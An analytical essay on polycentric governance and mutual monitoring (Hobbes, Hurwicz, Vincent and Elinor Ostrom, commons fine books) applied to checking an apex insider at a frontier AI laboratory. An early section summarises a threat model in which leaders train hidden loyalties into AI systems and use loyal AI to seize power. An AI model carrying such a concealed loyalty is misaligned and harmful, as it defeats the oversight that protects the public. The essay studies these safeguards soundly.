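# Polycentric governance and mutual monitoring without a supreme authority

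## Who supervises the highest supervisor

Polycentric governance is government by many formally independent decision centres that have overlapping powers and adjust to one another under shared rules, with no single body in final charge. The American political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom spent much of their careers studying it. Vincent worked mostly on federalism and city government, and Elinor mostly on how farmers and fishers manage shared water, fish and pasture. In such arrangements, the people bound by a rule, or agents answerable to them, do much of the policing by watching one another. The Ostroms called this mutual monitoring.

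Polycentric governance is an answer to an old problem. People who hold power over others need supervision, and so do their supervisors. If every supervisor needs another, the chain either never ends or ends with someone nobody checks. This problem, called the regress of oversight, has become a practical question about frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

### The chain above a laboratory

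Suppose a frontier AI laboratory's newest model can write software, plan operations and break into computer networks better than nearly any human expert. The laboratory logs every use of the model, limits who may alter its training, and employs a security team to look for misuse by staff. These controls work fairly well against a junior engineer who wants to steal the model or secretly change it. But the people who run the controls answer, directly or indirectly, to the chief executive, so if the chief executive misuses the model, they report the misuse to the person responsible for it.

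An apex insider is a person at the top of an organisation who might misuse its power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how one person or a very small group could seize a state with the help of advanced AI. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, whose ability to refuse has been a real safeguard. AI systems able to do the same work would remove it. Leaders could replace staff with systems loyal only to them. They could also train a hidden loyalty into systems that other institutions, including armed forces, later adopt. Or they could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves and use them to gather power until nobody could resist. This is a forecast about systems broadly more capable than people, and readers may reasonably doubt how soon it applies. Still, hiding a loyalty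 and hoarding a capability require authority over training and access, which a laboratory's chief executive has.

The natural response is to put somebody above the chief executive, or at least beside him.

The security team comes closest to supervising the chief executive. Its members can refuse an order, keep their own copy of the logs, or resign publicly. But the chief executive appoints the head of the team, sets its budget and can grant exceptions to its rules. The laboratory could fix this by giving the team the power to revoke his access to the model, but the head of security would then control that access.

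A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, but most directors are part-time and see what management shows them. To check an insider at the top of the company, the board needs its own sources of information and a real ability to take control of the model. A majority of directors, or whoever appoints that majority, can then do whatever the chief executive could have done.

A government regulator is outside the company, so no director can dismiss it. It can inspect the laboratory, fine it and perhaps shut it down. The more power the regulator has over what happens to the model, the more it matters who runs the regulator, and in most countries the current government has a large say in that. The head of government can usually find a way to replace a troublesome agency head, and also commands the armed forces. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count political leaders among the possible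 plotters, alongside the heads of AI projects.

These steps help somewhat. Each adds a person the plotter would have to corrupt or deceive, and a regulator who goes months without using the model has fewer chances to abuse it than the executive who uses it daily. But there is still someone at the top of the chain, just a different person. In many countries, courts, legislatures and voters check the head of government. But voters are among the people the head of government governs, so relying on them already means giving up the idea that each supervisor must have a superior.

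### Where the chain can stop

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traces the problem to the Roman satirist Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over wives because nobody could trust the guards. Plato was more optimistic some five centuries earlier. In the *Republic*, Socrates' companion Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

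Hurwicz worked in mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result, and he explains why even well-designed rules need guards. Economists describe a set of rules as a game in which each player has a list of possible moves and each combination of moves has an outcome. A combination is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own move. Hurwicz rejects some economists' conclusion that rules with such an equilibrium enforce themselves, because the calculation covers only the moves that the rules allow. The "true game", as he calls it, also includes illegal moves, and a player with nothing to gain from another legal move may gain a great deal by cheating. By his definition, enforcement succeeds when the outcomes of the true game make illegal moves less attractive than legal ones.

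Suppose a laboratory requires two executives to approve any change to a model's training. The executives may have no reason to depart from this procedure if they consider only the options it lists. But one of them could also tell an engineer to skip the second signature, which is not a listed option. Somebody has to deter that, and that person can break the rules too. Hurwicz calls this an "infinite regress of guardians" and observes that an infinite number of guardians is not usually available. One guardian can watch several people, which reduces the number needed, but the capacity for guarding may still run out.

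There are three things to do with such a chain:

- Stop it at an apex, meaning the highest authority in a hierarchy, which no other body can overrule or punish, and argue that an unchecked apex is trustworthy or at least tolerable.
- Let it run on, adding a supervisor whenever the last one looks doubtful. In practice this means stopping wherever money or patience gives out, at an apex that nobody deliberately chose.
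- Close it, so that those who check answer in turn to the people they check, or to others of equal standing.

Hurwicz is less pessimistic than Juvenal because he observes, from what he calls casual empiricism, that people keep and enforce many rules. Some enforcement needs no human guardian, such as a car park device that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by an unauthorised exit. He puts more weight on people he calls intervenors, such as honest judges, whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have the power or standing to discourage misconduct among the guardians below them. He thinks such people exist but may be rare, and that elective office can help where they are missing.

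A technical lock on the laboratory's model resembles the tyre-slashing device, but whoever designed the lock can probably replace it. The intervenor resembles Plato's trusted guardian, with better evidence behind him, and an organisation should look for such a person when it picks its leaders. But he offers no safeguard if the person running the laboratory is not like him.

Hurwicz discusses the closed chain only in a footnote to the lecture. He reports there that Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues James Walker and Roy Gardner agree with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes that enforcement is important, but disagree that it must come from an outside authority. They emphasize enforcement by group members on one another. However, Hurwicz notes in the main text that a normally law-abiding player may see no advantage in obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it. Guards who rely on one another's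 honesty could therefore become corrupt together.

### Hobbes's argument for a single sovereign

In *Leviathan* (1651), published soon after the English Civil War, Hobbes makes the classic case for leaving the highest ruler unsupervised. He argues that every alternative is worse and, unlike Glaucon, does not ask anyone to trust the ruler.

In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, the chapter in which he derives the need for a state, Hobbes holds that partiality, pride and revenge pull people away from fair dealing, so promises bind only where some power makes people afraid to break them: "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words." Where no such power exists, he says, each man will rely on his own strength, and may lawfully do so.

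Hobbes argues that enforcement requires a single supreme power because weaker arrangements fail. A small band gives no security, since a few more men on the other side can defeat it. A great multitude gives none while its members follow their separate judgements, because they will disagree about how to use their strength and get in one another's way. An alliance for a single war dissolves once the common enemy has gone. He also considers bees and ants, which live together without a ruler, and replies that they do not compete for honour, that their private good is the same as the common good, and that they agree by nature, while men must create agreement artificially. If a great multitude could keep justice with no common power over it, he says, then all mankind could do the same, and nobody would need government. So everyone must hand over all their strength to one man or one assembly. The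 supreme power may therefore be a parliament, as long as it is the only one.

Hobbes's sovereign is above the law. In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes argues that the subjects covenant with one another and the sovereign makes no covenant with them, so he has no promise to break. If he had made one, and some subjects accused him of breaking it while others disagreed, no judge could decide between them and they would be back to fighting. Nor may the subjects punish him, since they have authorised everything he does and would be punishing him for their own acts. Hobbes grants that a sovereign can behave wickedly, but denies that the word "injustice" applies. *Of Civil Laws* argues more briefly that a ruler who can repeal any law that troubles him was never bound by it.

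Hobbes sets out the regress in *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution*, where he lists the doctrines that ruin states. He argues that placing the laws above the sovereign also places a judge above him with power to punish him. That judge is a new sovereign, who needs a third to punish him in turn, "and so continually without end". In *Of Civil Laws*, Hobbes makes a similar argument against English lawyers who held that only parliament could control the common law. He replies that if anyone else may dissolve parliament, that person may also control it, and so "control their controllings".

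This seems right as an argument against ladders. It applies to the closed chain only if whoever can punish a body must stand above it in everything. But two bodies might punish each other over different matters, as when a court can convict a legislator and the legislature can remove a judge. Hobbes replies with a separate claim, that divided powers destroy each other. Where an assembly raises the money, one man commands, and laws need the consent of both and of a third body, he sees three factions and no government. He compares such a state to a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side. His evidence is the English Civil War, which he thinks would never have happened if most of England had not first believed that King, Lords and Commons shared the sovereign power.

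One war in one country is weak evidence for a universal law. But experience can test the claim, and the long survival of the United States under a constitution that divides power counts against it. Vincent Ostrom based much of his reply to Hobbes on that case.

Hobbes also expected readers to object that a ruler with unlimited power would abuse it. He answered, first, that the worst any government does to its people is scarcely noticeable beside the miseries of civil war, and second, that rulers gain little from harming their subjects, because the rulers' own strength comes from their subjects' vigour. The second answer assumes that the ruler needs the people. A king in 1651 needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, but the leaders in *AI-Enabled Coups* could use AI to do without them, and would then lack the motive for restraint that Hobbes was counting on. The first answer holds up better,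 because a fight between several rivals armed with such AI systems might be worse than rule by any one of them. That remains the best reason to take the idea of a single supreme authority seriously.

### What counts as polycentric

Vincent Ostrom (1991), in *The Meaning of American Federalism*, rejects the assumption that a society needs a "single center of supreme authority". A polycentric arrangement differs from anarchy, from markets, and from a central government that delegates a good deal.

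Each unit of a polycentric arrangement has limited authority to enforce common rules, which nobody has in anarchy. Ostrom follows Alexander Hamilton, who argued in *The Federalist* that an organisation is not a government if it cannot enforce its resolutions on individuals. The American Congress could not do this before the Constitution of 1789, and Ostrom thinks the United Nations cannot do it now. In the federal system he favours, every unit has its own executives and courts. Independent bodies that could only criticise one another would be much closer to the anarchy Hobbes feared.

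Firms in a market also adjust to one another, through prices and the loss of customers, but no firm may inspect a competitor's premises or fine it. Laboratories that only compete for business are therefore just a market. They would form part of a polycentric arrangement if shared rules gave them some right to examine one another and some way to penalize one another.

Delegation is the hardest of the three to tell apart from real polycentricity, because the two can look identical on paper. Power has merely been delegated if the centre can take it back on its own decision. By this standard, a laboratory with a safety committee, an ethics panel and an internal auditor still has one decision centre if the chief executive can dissolve all three. Ostrom's example is the Soviet Union. Its name described a union of republics governed by councils ("soviet" means council), but the leadership of the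 Communist Party ran it as an autocracy, and Lenin had supposed that the whole country could work like the German postal system. For the same reason, Ostrom is dissatisfied with the political scientist William Riker's definition of federalism, which requires a guarantee of each government's autonomy but accepts a mere statement in a constitution as the guarantee.

Two more terms come from Elinor Ostrom's work. A common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground or an underground water basin, is one that is hard to keep users out of and where each user's take leaves less for the rest. Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the breach. A farmer who takes water out of turn might pay a token fine the first time and lose his share of the water after the fifth. Much of the evidence that people can police one another comes from shared resources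 like these, and it applies to AI only by analogy. A frontier model is not a common-pool resource, because its owner can easily exclude everyone else, and that is a large part of the problem. The bodies that might do the checking are also different. They would be rival laboratories, states, insurers and civil organisations, and each can check an apex insider only to the extent that he cannot dismiss it.

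## Vincent Ostrom's argument that no authority need be supreme

Vincent Ostrom agrees with Hobbes that rules need enforcement, and that whoever enforces a rule needs more power than the person he enforces it against. Ostrom therefore thinks complete equality is impossible in any human society. He calls government a Faustian bargain, because people must use instruments of evil (the sword, in Hobbes's image) to get the benefits of peace, and rulers with the best intentions can do the greatest harm.

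Unlike Hobbes, Ostrom argues that this power doesn't need a single supreme holder. A constable has power over the thief he arrests, but somebody else can still have the power to arrest the constable. Each power can have limits, and each person who holds power can answer to somebody else for how they use it.

### The reply to Hobbes

The only restraint Hobbes left on his sovereign was a set of nineteen rules for living in peace, which he summed up as not doing to others what you would not have them do to you. The sovereign answers only to God for keeping them, but if he neglects them he risks rebellion. Hobbes called this the natural punishment for careless rule, and slaughter the natural punishment for rebellion. Ostrom finds this a poor safeguard and concludes that "the more authority is unified, the more irresponsible it becomes." Rebels who win need force to govern, so they set up an autocracy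 of their own, and their subjects are no more able than before to challenge an arbitrary order or discuss a different system.

Hobbes could grant all this and still say that civil war is worse. So Ostrom also has to show that an alternative is possible. He starts from a case that Hobbes allows, in which the sovereign is an assembly of all the citizens. Before such an assembly can pass a law, its members have to agree on who may attend, when they will meet, how many make a quorum and how to count votes. Ostrom calls these rules constitutional and separates them from the ordinary laws that the assembly then makes for daily life. The citizens must therefore have reached some agreement before they had a sovereign, which contradicts Hobbes's claim that only the unity of the ruler can make a crowd into one commonwealth.

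This is a good argument, though it proves less than Ostrom needs. It shows that people can agree on rules without a ruler, but they may not keep to the rules once somebody stands to gain by breaking them. Hobbes also noted that assemblies lose power to their own leaders. Ostrom agrees, and gives a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's character. Nobody can follow more than one speaker at a time, so in a meeting of more than a few hundred people, somebody has to set the agenda and choose who speaks, and that person comes to dominate. An assembly also needs people to act for it between meetings and to organise its defence. If it gives all these jobs to one agent, it runs a great risk that the agent will become its master.

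His remedy is to use several agents and give none of them control over the terms of their own authority. Changing the constitution takes a separate procedure, so officials may not do it by themselves. Different bodies make the laws, carry them out and judge disputes about them. Citizens take part directly as jurors and indirectly as voters, and hold rights they can enforce against officials. The scheme does not require officials to be especially virtuous, because an official who wants to protect his own position has a reason to resist a colleague who exceeds his authority. James Madison had proposed this reliance on "opposite and rival interests" in *The Federalist*.

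### Who answers to whom in a township

Ostrom learned much of this from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who visited the United States in 1831. Tocqueville noticed that people in New England carried out the laws every day, yet he could not find anyone directing them. "The mover can nowhere be discovered," he wrote, in a passage Ostrom quotes. Tocqueville thought township institutions limited the despotism of the majority and taught people how to be free.

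A township is small enough that we can trace Ostrom's principles through it person by person. Citizens vote on local rules and taxes at a town meeting. They elect a small board of selectmen to run the town's affairs between meetings, as well as other officers such as a tax collector. Courts hear disputes.

Suppose the selectmen tell the collector to take double the tax from a family that campaigned against them. The family can go to court because, on Ostrom's account, the right to due process lets a citizen require a judge to keep other officials, including other judges, within their powers. If the selectmen had no authority to give the order, it has no legal force. A collector who obeyed it was not acting as an official, so the family can hold him liable for the injury like any other person. This gives the collector a reason to refuse the order. A grand jury, a panel of citizens with power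 to investigate, can look into the matter, and the voters can replace the selectmen at the next election.

The judge's power is also limited where the family has a right to a jury, because he must then share the decision with citizens he did not choose. The town meeting cannot bypass the court by voting to double the family's tax itself, because the meeting's powers come from a charter and a state constitution that it cannot rewrite alone.

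The judge has authority over the selectmen while he hears the case, and they may have authority over him in some other matter, such as the tax on his house. The township avoids Hobbes's endless series of judges because each person has authority over only part of another's conduct. But this depends on the judge and the selectmen staying independent of each other. If they are old friends and the jurors are afraid of them, the family has the same legal rights but much less chance of using them.

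### How polycentricity got its definition

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the word "polycentric" in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). He distinguished tasks that people organise under a single command from tasks in which many independent people adjust to one another under common rules. In science, one of his main examples, researchers choose their problems based on what others have found, and other researchers decide whether to accept the results, without a chief scientist to direct them.

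Ostrom reports that he discovered Polanyi's use of the word only after he had published his own. In 1961 he, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren wrote a paper on American metropolitan areas. Many reformers thought these areas, with their dozens of overlapping cities and districts, were chaotic and should each have one government. They replied that a polycentric area has many centres of decision "formally independent of each other", and that only observation can show whether the centres work together as a system. Elinor Ostrom (2009) quotes the definition in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*. According to the 1961 paper, the centres form a system to the extent that they take one another into account as competitors, make contracts and cooperate, or use "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts".

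The last phrase is awkward for anyone who argues that no authority need be supreme, since a central mechanism that settles every conflict might itself be a supreme authority. Vincent Ostrom seems to have seen this. When he restated the definition in 1991, he added that conflicts can also be resolved by noncentral means.

Ostrom takes an example from the history of Western law. He follows the legal historian Harold Berman, who traced Western law to a struggle that began in 1075, when Pope Gregory VII tried to free the Church from the control of secular rulers. The Church claimed the right to judge whether kings kept God's law and to expel them from the Christian community if they did not. Kings and emperors resisted, and the two sides had no common superior to decide between them. Ostrom thinks their long dispute made it normal to contest authority, and that independent courts grew out of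 this. He admits that wars continued throughout. The example supports the claim that law can develop between powers with no common superior, but it does little to answer Hobbes's fear of the harm those powers will do to everyone else in the meantime.

Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) defined a polycentric order as one where many elements adjust to one another "within a general system of rules" while each acts independently. The wording is close to Polanyi's. Because the definition includes shared rules, somebody has to say what the rules require when the parties disagree.

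Ostrom was uneasy with Polanyi's description of polycentric orders as spontaneous. Drivers may have settled by habit on which side of the road to use, but nobody who has read Madison's notes on the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, he says, will think the American federal union came about by accident. People have to design and keep repairing such systems. They also need experience of running them, which a written constitution cannot supply.

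### What the police studies measured

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University in Bloomington tested the reformers' complaint about metropolitan areas by studying the police. They began in Indianapolis, where they compared three small communities that had their own police departments with similar nearby neighbourhoods that the large city department served. Residents of the small communities generally reported service that was as good or better. The comparison was careful, but it covered only a few places in one city.

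The group then extended the work to 80 metropolitan areas. Elinor Ostrom reports that residents rarely received the same service from more than one department, so the overlap that worried reformers rarely meant paying twice. The researchers also compared departments' output with the staff and equipment they used. The most efficient departments in areas with many departments produced more with the same resources than the most efficient ones in areas with few.

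However, areas with a small number of providers did better at work that supports the police on the street, such as radio communications and crime laboratories. The studies therefore show that the best size differs by task and that the general case for merging departments was wrong. They don't show that more fragmentation is always an improvement.

Elinor Ostrom uses this work and earlier research on California's water supply to give some reasons why many small governments can do well. Small and medium-sized cities are better than large ones at monitoring performance and costs. Residents who dislike the service can move to another town. A small city can also buy services from a larger producer and change the contract if dissatisfied, which a neighbourhood inside a big city cannot do.

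The studies compared existing places, so areas with many departments may have differed from the others in ways that also affected policing. More importantly for the question of whether any authority must be supreme, the studies measured the quality and efficiency of a service. They did not measure resistance to a seizure of power, such as whether neighbouring departments would stop a police chief who tried to take over a city. A department could answer calls quickly and still follow any order from a corrupt mayor.

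The studies count against Hobbes's claim that people who follow their separate judgements get in one another's way, since the police departments in these 80 areas generally did not. But the departments were doing routine work in a country that already had courts, state governments and an army.

### Whether the courts become the new apex

If a polycentric order needs shared rules, whoever has the final say on those rules may in effect be the supreme authority, as Hobbes would have argued.

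Ostrom answers that the American design makes only the law supreme, not any person or body. He relies on an old maxim that nobody is fit to judge his own cause. A single supreme authority must break this maxim, because nobody else can judge complaints against that authority. Under a limited constitution, a court can refuse to enforce a statute that goes beyond the legislature's powers. Hamilton described the courts as standing between the people and the legislature to keep the legislature within those powers. But even if a court makes the final decision in a dispute, it cannot govern, because it has to wait for somebody to bring a case, depends on other officials to carry out its judgment, and cannot amend the constitution it interprets.

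Ostrom places the remaining authority with the people of each state. A follower of Hobbes might then argue, with some reason, that the people are the supreme authority, since they can change the constitution and no one can overrule them. But they act as voters, jurors or members of a convention, under different rules for each role, and they have to obey the law in the meantime. Even if they are called sovereign, they are far from Hobbes's sovereign, because they never act as a single body that can issue whatever orders it likes.

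The harder problem is that the courts might stop enforcing the limits, and Ostrom thought that in one important respect they had. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that a national law on wages and hours applied to a city's transit authority. The reasoning concerned Ostrom more than the result. The Constitution allows Congress to regulate commerce among the states, and the courts had come to read this as covering anything that affects such commerce. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, could find no workable limit to that power. He concluded that the states should rely for protection mainly on their role in electing and making up the national government.

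Ostrom believed that this left Congress, the president and the courts free to decide among themselves how far national power extended. He called the likely result the central-government trap, in which people unintentionally give away their own options, and warned that it put constitutional democracy at risk. He did not think the courts had given up entirely, since they had stopped President Nixon from withholding money that Congress had voted to spend, but he described this as one of the rare recent decisions of its kind.

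Even if his view of *Garcia* is wrong, the limits on Congress were only as strong as the Court's willingness to apply them. Formal independence makes checking possible but doesn't guarantee it. Congress could not dismiss the judges at will, yet they were still reluctant to stand in its way. This is closer to Hurwicz's worry about guards who go wrong together than to anything in Hobbes, because the separate bodies still exist but have stopped checking one another.

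When officials fail in this way, the remaining safeguard is the citizens, so Ostrom's argument depends heavily on an informed public. He says that structural arrangements "cannot suffice" without the right habits of heart and mind, and he quotes Tocqueville's opinion that only a very enlightened people could have invented the American constitution or made it work. He contrasts this with Russia under the tsars and Stalin, where a careless remark could count as treason. People there learned to censor themselves, and a public that cannot talk about its government cannot find out what is wrong with it. Secrecy can do similar damage in a democracy. Ostrom points out that although British-style parliaments are supreme in theory, ministers who take oaths of secrecy can keep a good deal from them.

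Ostrom partly answers the worry that this asks too much of ordinary citizens. Rival officials and parties expose one another's failures as they fight, so the public does not have to discover everything for itself. The structure therefore helps produce the informed public it depends on. But a society that loses either the structure or the informed public may soon lose the other.

Wagner (2005), in *Self-governance, polycentrism, and federalism*, illustrates how that could happen. Three people own land in a small town, and one of them, Prima, wants to drain her marsh for a swimming pool. The other two enjoy the birds there. They could pay her to keep the marsh, but it is cheaper to outvote her and make it a public bird sanctuary. Wagner suggests that if this happens often enough, people lose the belief that self-government requires, that they shouldn't take what belongs to others, and learn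 from their institutions that they may take it if they can win over some key legislators.

Aligica and Boettke (2010), in *The Two Social Philosophies of Ostroms' Institutionalism*, find two bodies of thought in Vincent and Elinor Ostrom's work, one about many centres of power and the other about knowledge, error and learning. They leave open whether the two are consistent. The first needs the second, at least to explain how a society can do without a supreme authority. Vincent Ostrom shows that a society can arrange its offices so that nobody is beyond challenge, but whether anybody will challenge officeholders depends on what people know and are willing to do. He does not specify how much knowledge is enough.

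### The costs Ostrom admitted

Ostrom concedes that using power to check power can sharpen conflict and end in stalemate. He prefers a temporary stalemate to an answer imposed by one central authority, because people who cannot overrule their opponents have to look for a solution that both sides can accept. That is plausible when a decision can wait, as most decisions about roads and schools can, but in an emergency the delay may do more damage than a poor decision.

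In the extreme case, Ostrom says, rival factions fight endlessly for control of the means of coercion, and neighbours become enemies, which is very nearly what Hobbes predicted. Ostrom thinks mutual trust and a habit of solving problems together can prevent such conflict, while Hobbes thought only fear of a common power could. Neither says how to tell in advance which kind of society one lives in.

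Polycentric governance also has smaller drawbacks. Ostrom complains that Americans have little time to think when everybody demands a hearing. He also expects people who are free to experiment to fail more often than they succeed.

The most serious weakness is that somebody may gain control of all the offices that are supposed to check one another. After the American Civil War, party bosses in many places controlled who could stand for office. A boss whose candidates won the legislative, executive and judicial posts could override the separation of powers without amending the constitution, because the officials all owed him their jobs. Reformers first tried to replace the bosses' candidates with honest ones, but seldom kept their coalitions together for long. They made more progress when they changed state constitutions and introduced primary elections, in which any dissident could challenge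 the party leaders' chosen candidate.

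## Elinor Ostrom on how users of a commons watch and punish one another

Vincent Ostrom's system works only if people will challenge those who break the rules, and there is good reason to think they won't. Catching a water thief takes time and may start a feud with his family. Whoever catches him spends the time and takes the risk alone, while everyone else on the canal shares the benefit, so each farmer would rather leave the job to a neighbour. Leaving others to punish rule-breakers is known as second-order free-riding. If all the farmers do it, nobody enforces the rules, and they are only words, as Hobbes argued.

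In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied farmers, herders and fishers who had policed a common-pool resource themselves, in some places for centuries, and tried to explain why they made the effort. She considered only fairly small resources, each within one country, on which 50 to 15,000 people depended for much of their income. She chose her main cases because they had lasted, so they support only limited conclusions.

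### Eight design principles

The detailed rules varied a great deal. In Japanese mountain villages the right to use the commons belonged to established households, in a Swiss village individual men inherited it, and around Valencia the right to water came with the land. Ostrom thought this variety was part of the explanation, since each set of rules suited its own terrain and customs. She then looked for more general features that the lasting arrangements shared, and arrived at eight "design principles":

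1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The limits on use suit local conditions and match what users must contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions are graduated, so a first offence costs little.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
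7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, small groups join together into bigger ones, and each layer has its own work to do.

Ostrom called her list of eight conditions speculative and did not claim that an arrangement must meet all of them to survive. Two of the conditions, monitoring and graduated sanctions, bear most directly on oversight. She was surprised that the users did so much of the policing and that their first penalties were so low.

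### Monitoring as a by-product

In the early 1970s about 100 fishers in Alanya, Turkey, quarrelled over the best fishing spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a better system by trial and error. Each September they list every licensed fisher, including those outside the cooperative, and draw lots for named sites. The sites are far enough apart that a net at one does not block the fish from the next. From September to January each boat moves one site east every day, and after January it moves west, which gives everyone an equal chance at the best sites as the fish migrate.

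The fishers can enforce this system themselves, without inspectors. A crew with a good site for the day will almost certainly arrive early and catch anyone who has sneaked over from a poor site. They will defend their place, by force if necessary, and the other fishers will support them because they want the same protection when they have a good site. There have been few breaches, and the fishers have settled them easily at the local coffeehouse.

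An irrigation rota can work in much the same way. In Valencia, when water is short, it passes along the canal from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer may take as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none, and then the next farmer opens his gate. Anyone who isn't ready has to wait for the next round. So as his turn approaches, a farmer works in the fields closest to the canal, where he can see what the man ahead of him is doing. The man ahead would like to finish late and the farmer waiting would like to start early, but each stops the other by being there, and neither spends extra time on monitoring.

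Mutual monitoring of this kind depends on breaches being easy to see, and on the person best placed to see a breach being the one it hurts most. A landowner who pumps too much groundwater lowers the water level slightly for everybody, and no particular neighbour is there to see it happen. But users can also choose rules that are easier to monitor. The fishers of a Nova Scotia harbour that the anthropologist Anthony Davis calls Port Lameron divide their waters by type of gear. Anyone can see what gear a boat is using, while checking the size of each catch would take much more work.

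### What the fine books recorded

The *huertas* of eastern Spain are irrigated farming areas around towns such as Valencia, Murcia and Alicante. Water is scarce enough that farmers watch one another and also employ guards. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two of Valencia's canals met in a monastery to settle who had rights to water, how to share it in bad years, which officials to elect and what fines to charge.

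The historian Thomas Glick studied surviving books of fines from nearby Castellón, which had a very similar system. The books list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42 percent concerned attempts to get water the farmer had no right to, and the others concerned harm to neighbours or waste, such as flooding a road.

Ostrom uses these figures to estimate how often people stole water. Castellón had roughly 1,000 households. If each household had a turn about every two weeks, it had around 25 chances a year to take water illegally, for a total of 25,000. The books record about 200 illegal takings a year, or 0.8 percent. The guards must have missed some, but even if the true number was four times as high, farmers stole on only about 3 percent of their chances.

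This is a rough estimate, because nobody knows how much the guards missed, and a guard who took a bribe wouldn't have written it down. But the books show that enforcement was a normal part of life. About a third of the farmers would have had some encounter with a guard in a given year.

A more recent example comes from the Philippines, where nine irrigation societies jointly maintained a brush dam 100 metres long. The river destroyed it every year, in some years three or four times. Robert Siy found that working members owed an average of 39 days of labour in 1980 and missed only about two. The societies divided the dam into sections, so each work team could see the others' progress. They fined absent members, and only one society had serious trouble collecting the fines.

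### Complying as long as others do

Hobbes thought people would keep their promises only if they feared punishment. Game theorists had shown that people who deal with one another repeatedly might cooperate without punishment, as long as each expects the others to do the same. Ostrom thinks both are partly right. She borrows the idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who developed it to explain why people pay taxes. Most taxpayers pay without anyone forcing them, but they know the state will force anyone it catches evading to pay. They are willing to pay when they believe the government will keep its side of the bargain and other people are paying too.

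Ostrom's farmers punish evaders themselves, whereas Levi's theory usually relies on a ruler to do it. Each farmer promises to keep the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others do. This gives him a reason to watch his neighbours, because otherwise he can't tell whether they are keeping the rules.

Ostrom's main answer to second-order free-riding is that monitoring benefits the person who does it, whereas earlier theorists had treated it as only a burden. A farmer who checks the canal and finds nobody stealing learns that he can safely go on following the rules. Some monitors also get more obvious rewards. In the huertas an accuser received a third of the fine, in some Japanese villages the detectives kept the sake that offenders paid, and people who caught offenders gained standing with their neighbours.

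Her account also allows for some cheating. In many of the theorists' models, one breach makes everyone stop cooperating for good, but real villages are more forgiving. In the Japanese village of Yamanaka during the depression of the 1930s, nearly everybody broke the rules of the commons, sneaking in at night and cutting trees above the permitted size. The inspectors saw this but kept quiet because they sympathised with the offenders and thought the trouble would pass. According to Margaret McKean, who studied these villages, people stole only out of desperation and the commons survived.

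How much cheating a village can tolerate depends on how much harm the cheating does. During a severe drought in another Japanese village, Shiwa, a single farmer could do great damage by breaking a dike to let water into his own field. The guards were as tempted as anyone, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over.

### Why the first fine can be small

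The officials at Castellón could impose heavy fines but usually charged "a few pennies at the most". Fines varied with the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the offender could afford. Such small fines seem a poor deterrent, since a farmer whose crop is dying would willingly pay a few pennies for water.

Ostrom argues that the fine has other uses. The offender learns from it that somebody is watching and that other people who try the same thing will probably get caught too, so he becomes more confident that his neighbours are keeping the rules. Hearing about the case also reassures the neighbours. And since families there farm the same plots for generations, the damage to his reputation may hurt him much more than the fine.

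A heavy fine could also do harm, because a farmer who normally keeps the rules but once takes water in a desperate week will resent it and may stop cooperating altogether. The people who set the penalty know they could be in his position next year. Low fines also kept the guards on reasonable terms with the farmers they had to watch.

An offender may sometimes have a good reason for breaking a rule. In one Japanese village, a guard found thirty people in the commons before the official opening day, including the heads of some leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetable trellises and believed the headman had set the date too late to save the crop. The village still fined them, but asked for a donation to the school instead of the usual sake.

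Penalties rise for repeat offenders and in some places can end in banishment. Several of the Philippine irrigation societies can expel a member and confiscate his land. At Port Lameron, a fisher who found another man's gear across his own complained over the radio, and others who were listening supported him. Everyone understood that they might cut the offender's lines next, and he apologised.

Two-thirds of the people listed in a year's fine book at Castellón appear only once. This fits Ostrom's theory that a mild penalty is usually enough. But some of them might never have stolen again even without a fine, and others may have avoided the guards the next time.

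In this theory, small fines work only if people expect to get caught. A farmer who steals several times without being noticed learns that the guards miss a lot, so he steals more often. When his neighbours notice, they start stealing too. A village with weak monitoring can't rely on small fines, and large ones might not work either.

### How the chain of guards closes

In modern Valencia, the farmers on each of seven canals elect a chief officer, called the syndic, every two or three years. He must farm his own land on the canal. He appoints the ditch-riders who patrol it, and the farmers pay them. A farmer with a complaint against a neighbour, a ditch-rider or the syndic can take it to the water court. The court meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral, without lawyers and in front of many onlookers. The judges are the syndics, but the syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the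 decision.

The ditch-riders watch the farmers, the syndic watches the ditch-riders, and the farmers watch both. The chain of supervisors thus returns to the farmers after two steps, forming the closed chain that Hurwicz mentioned in his footnote. It works without unusually honest guards because the farmers have their own reasons to watch. If a ditch-rider gives a friend extra water, the farmer next in line is still waiting for his own. Ostrom also values the duplication, because the farmers keep watching when a guard is lazy, so one failure doesn't make the whole system collapse.

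But guards may answer to only some of the farmers they police. In Alicante, a farmer needed 1.2 hectares to vote for the executive commission and 3.6 hectares to serve on it. Since 63 percent of farms there were smaller than one hectare, many farmers probably had no say in who ran the system that policed them.

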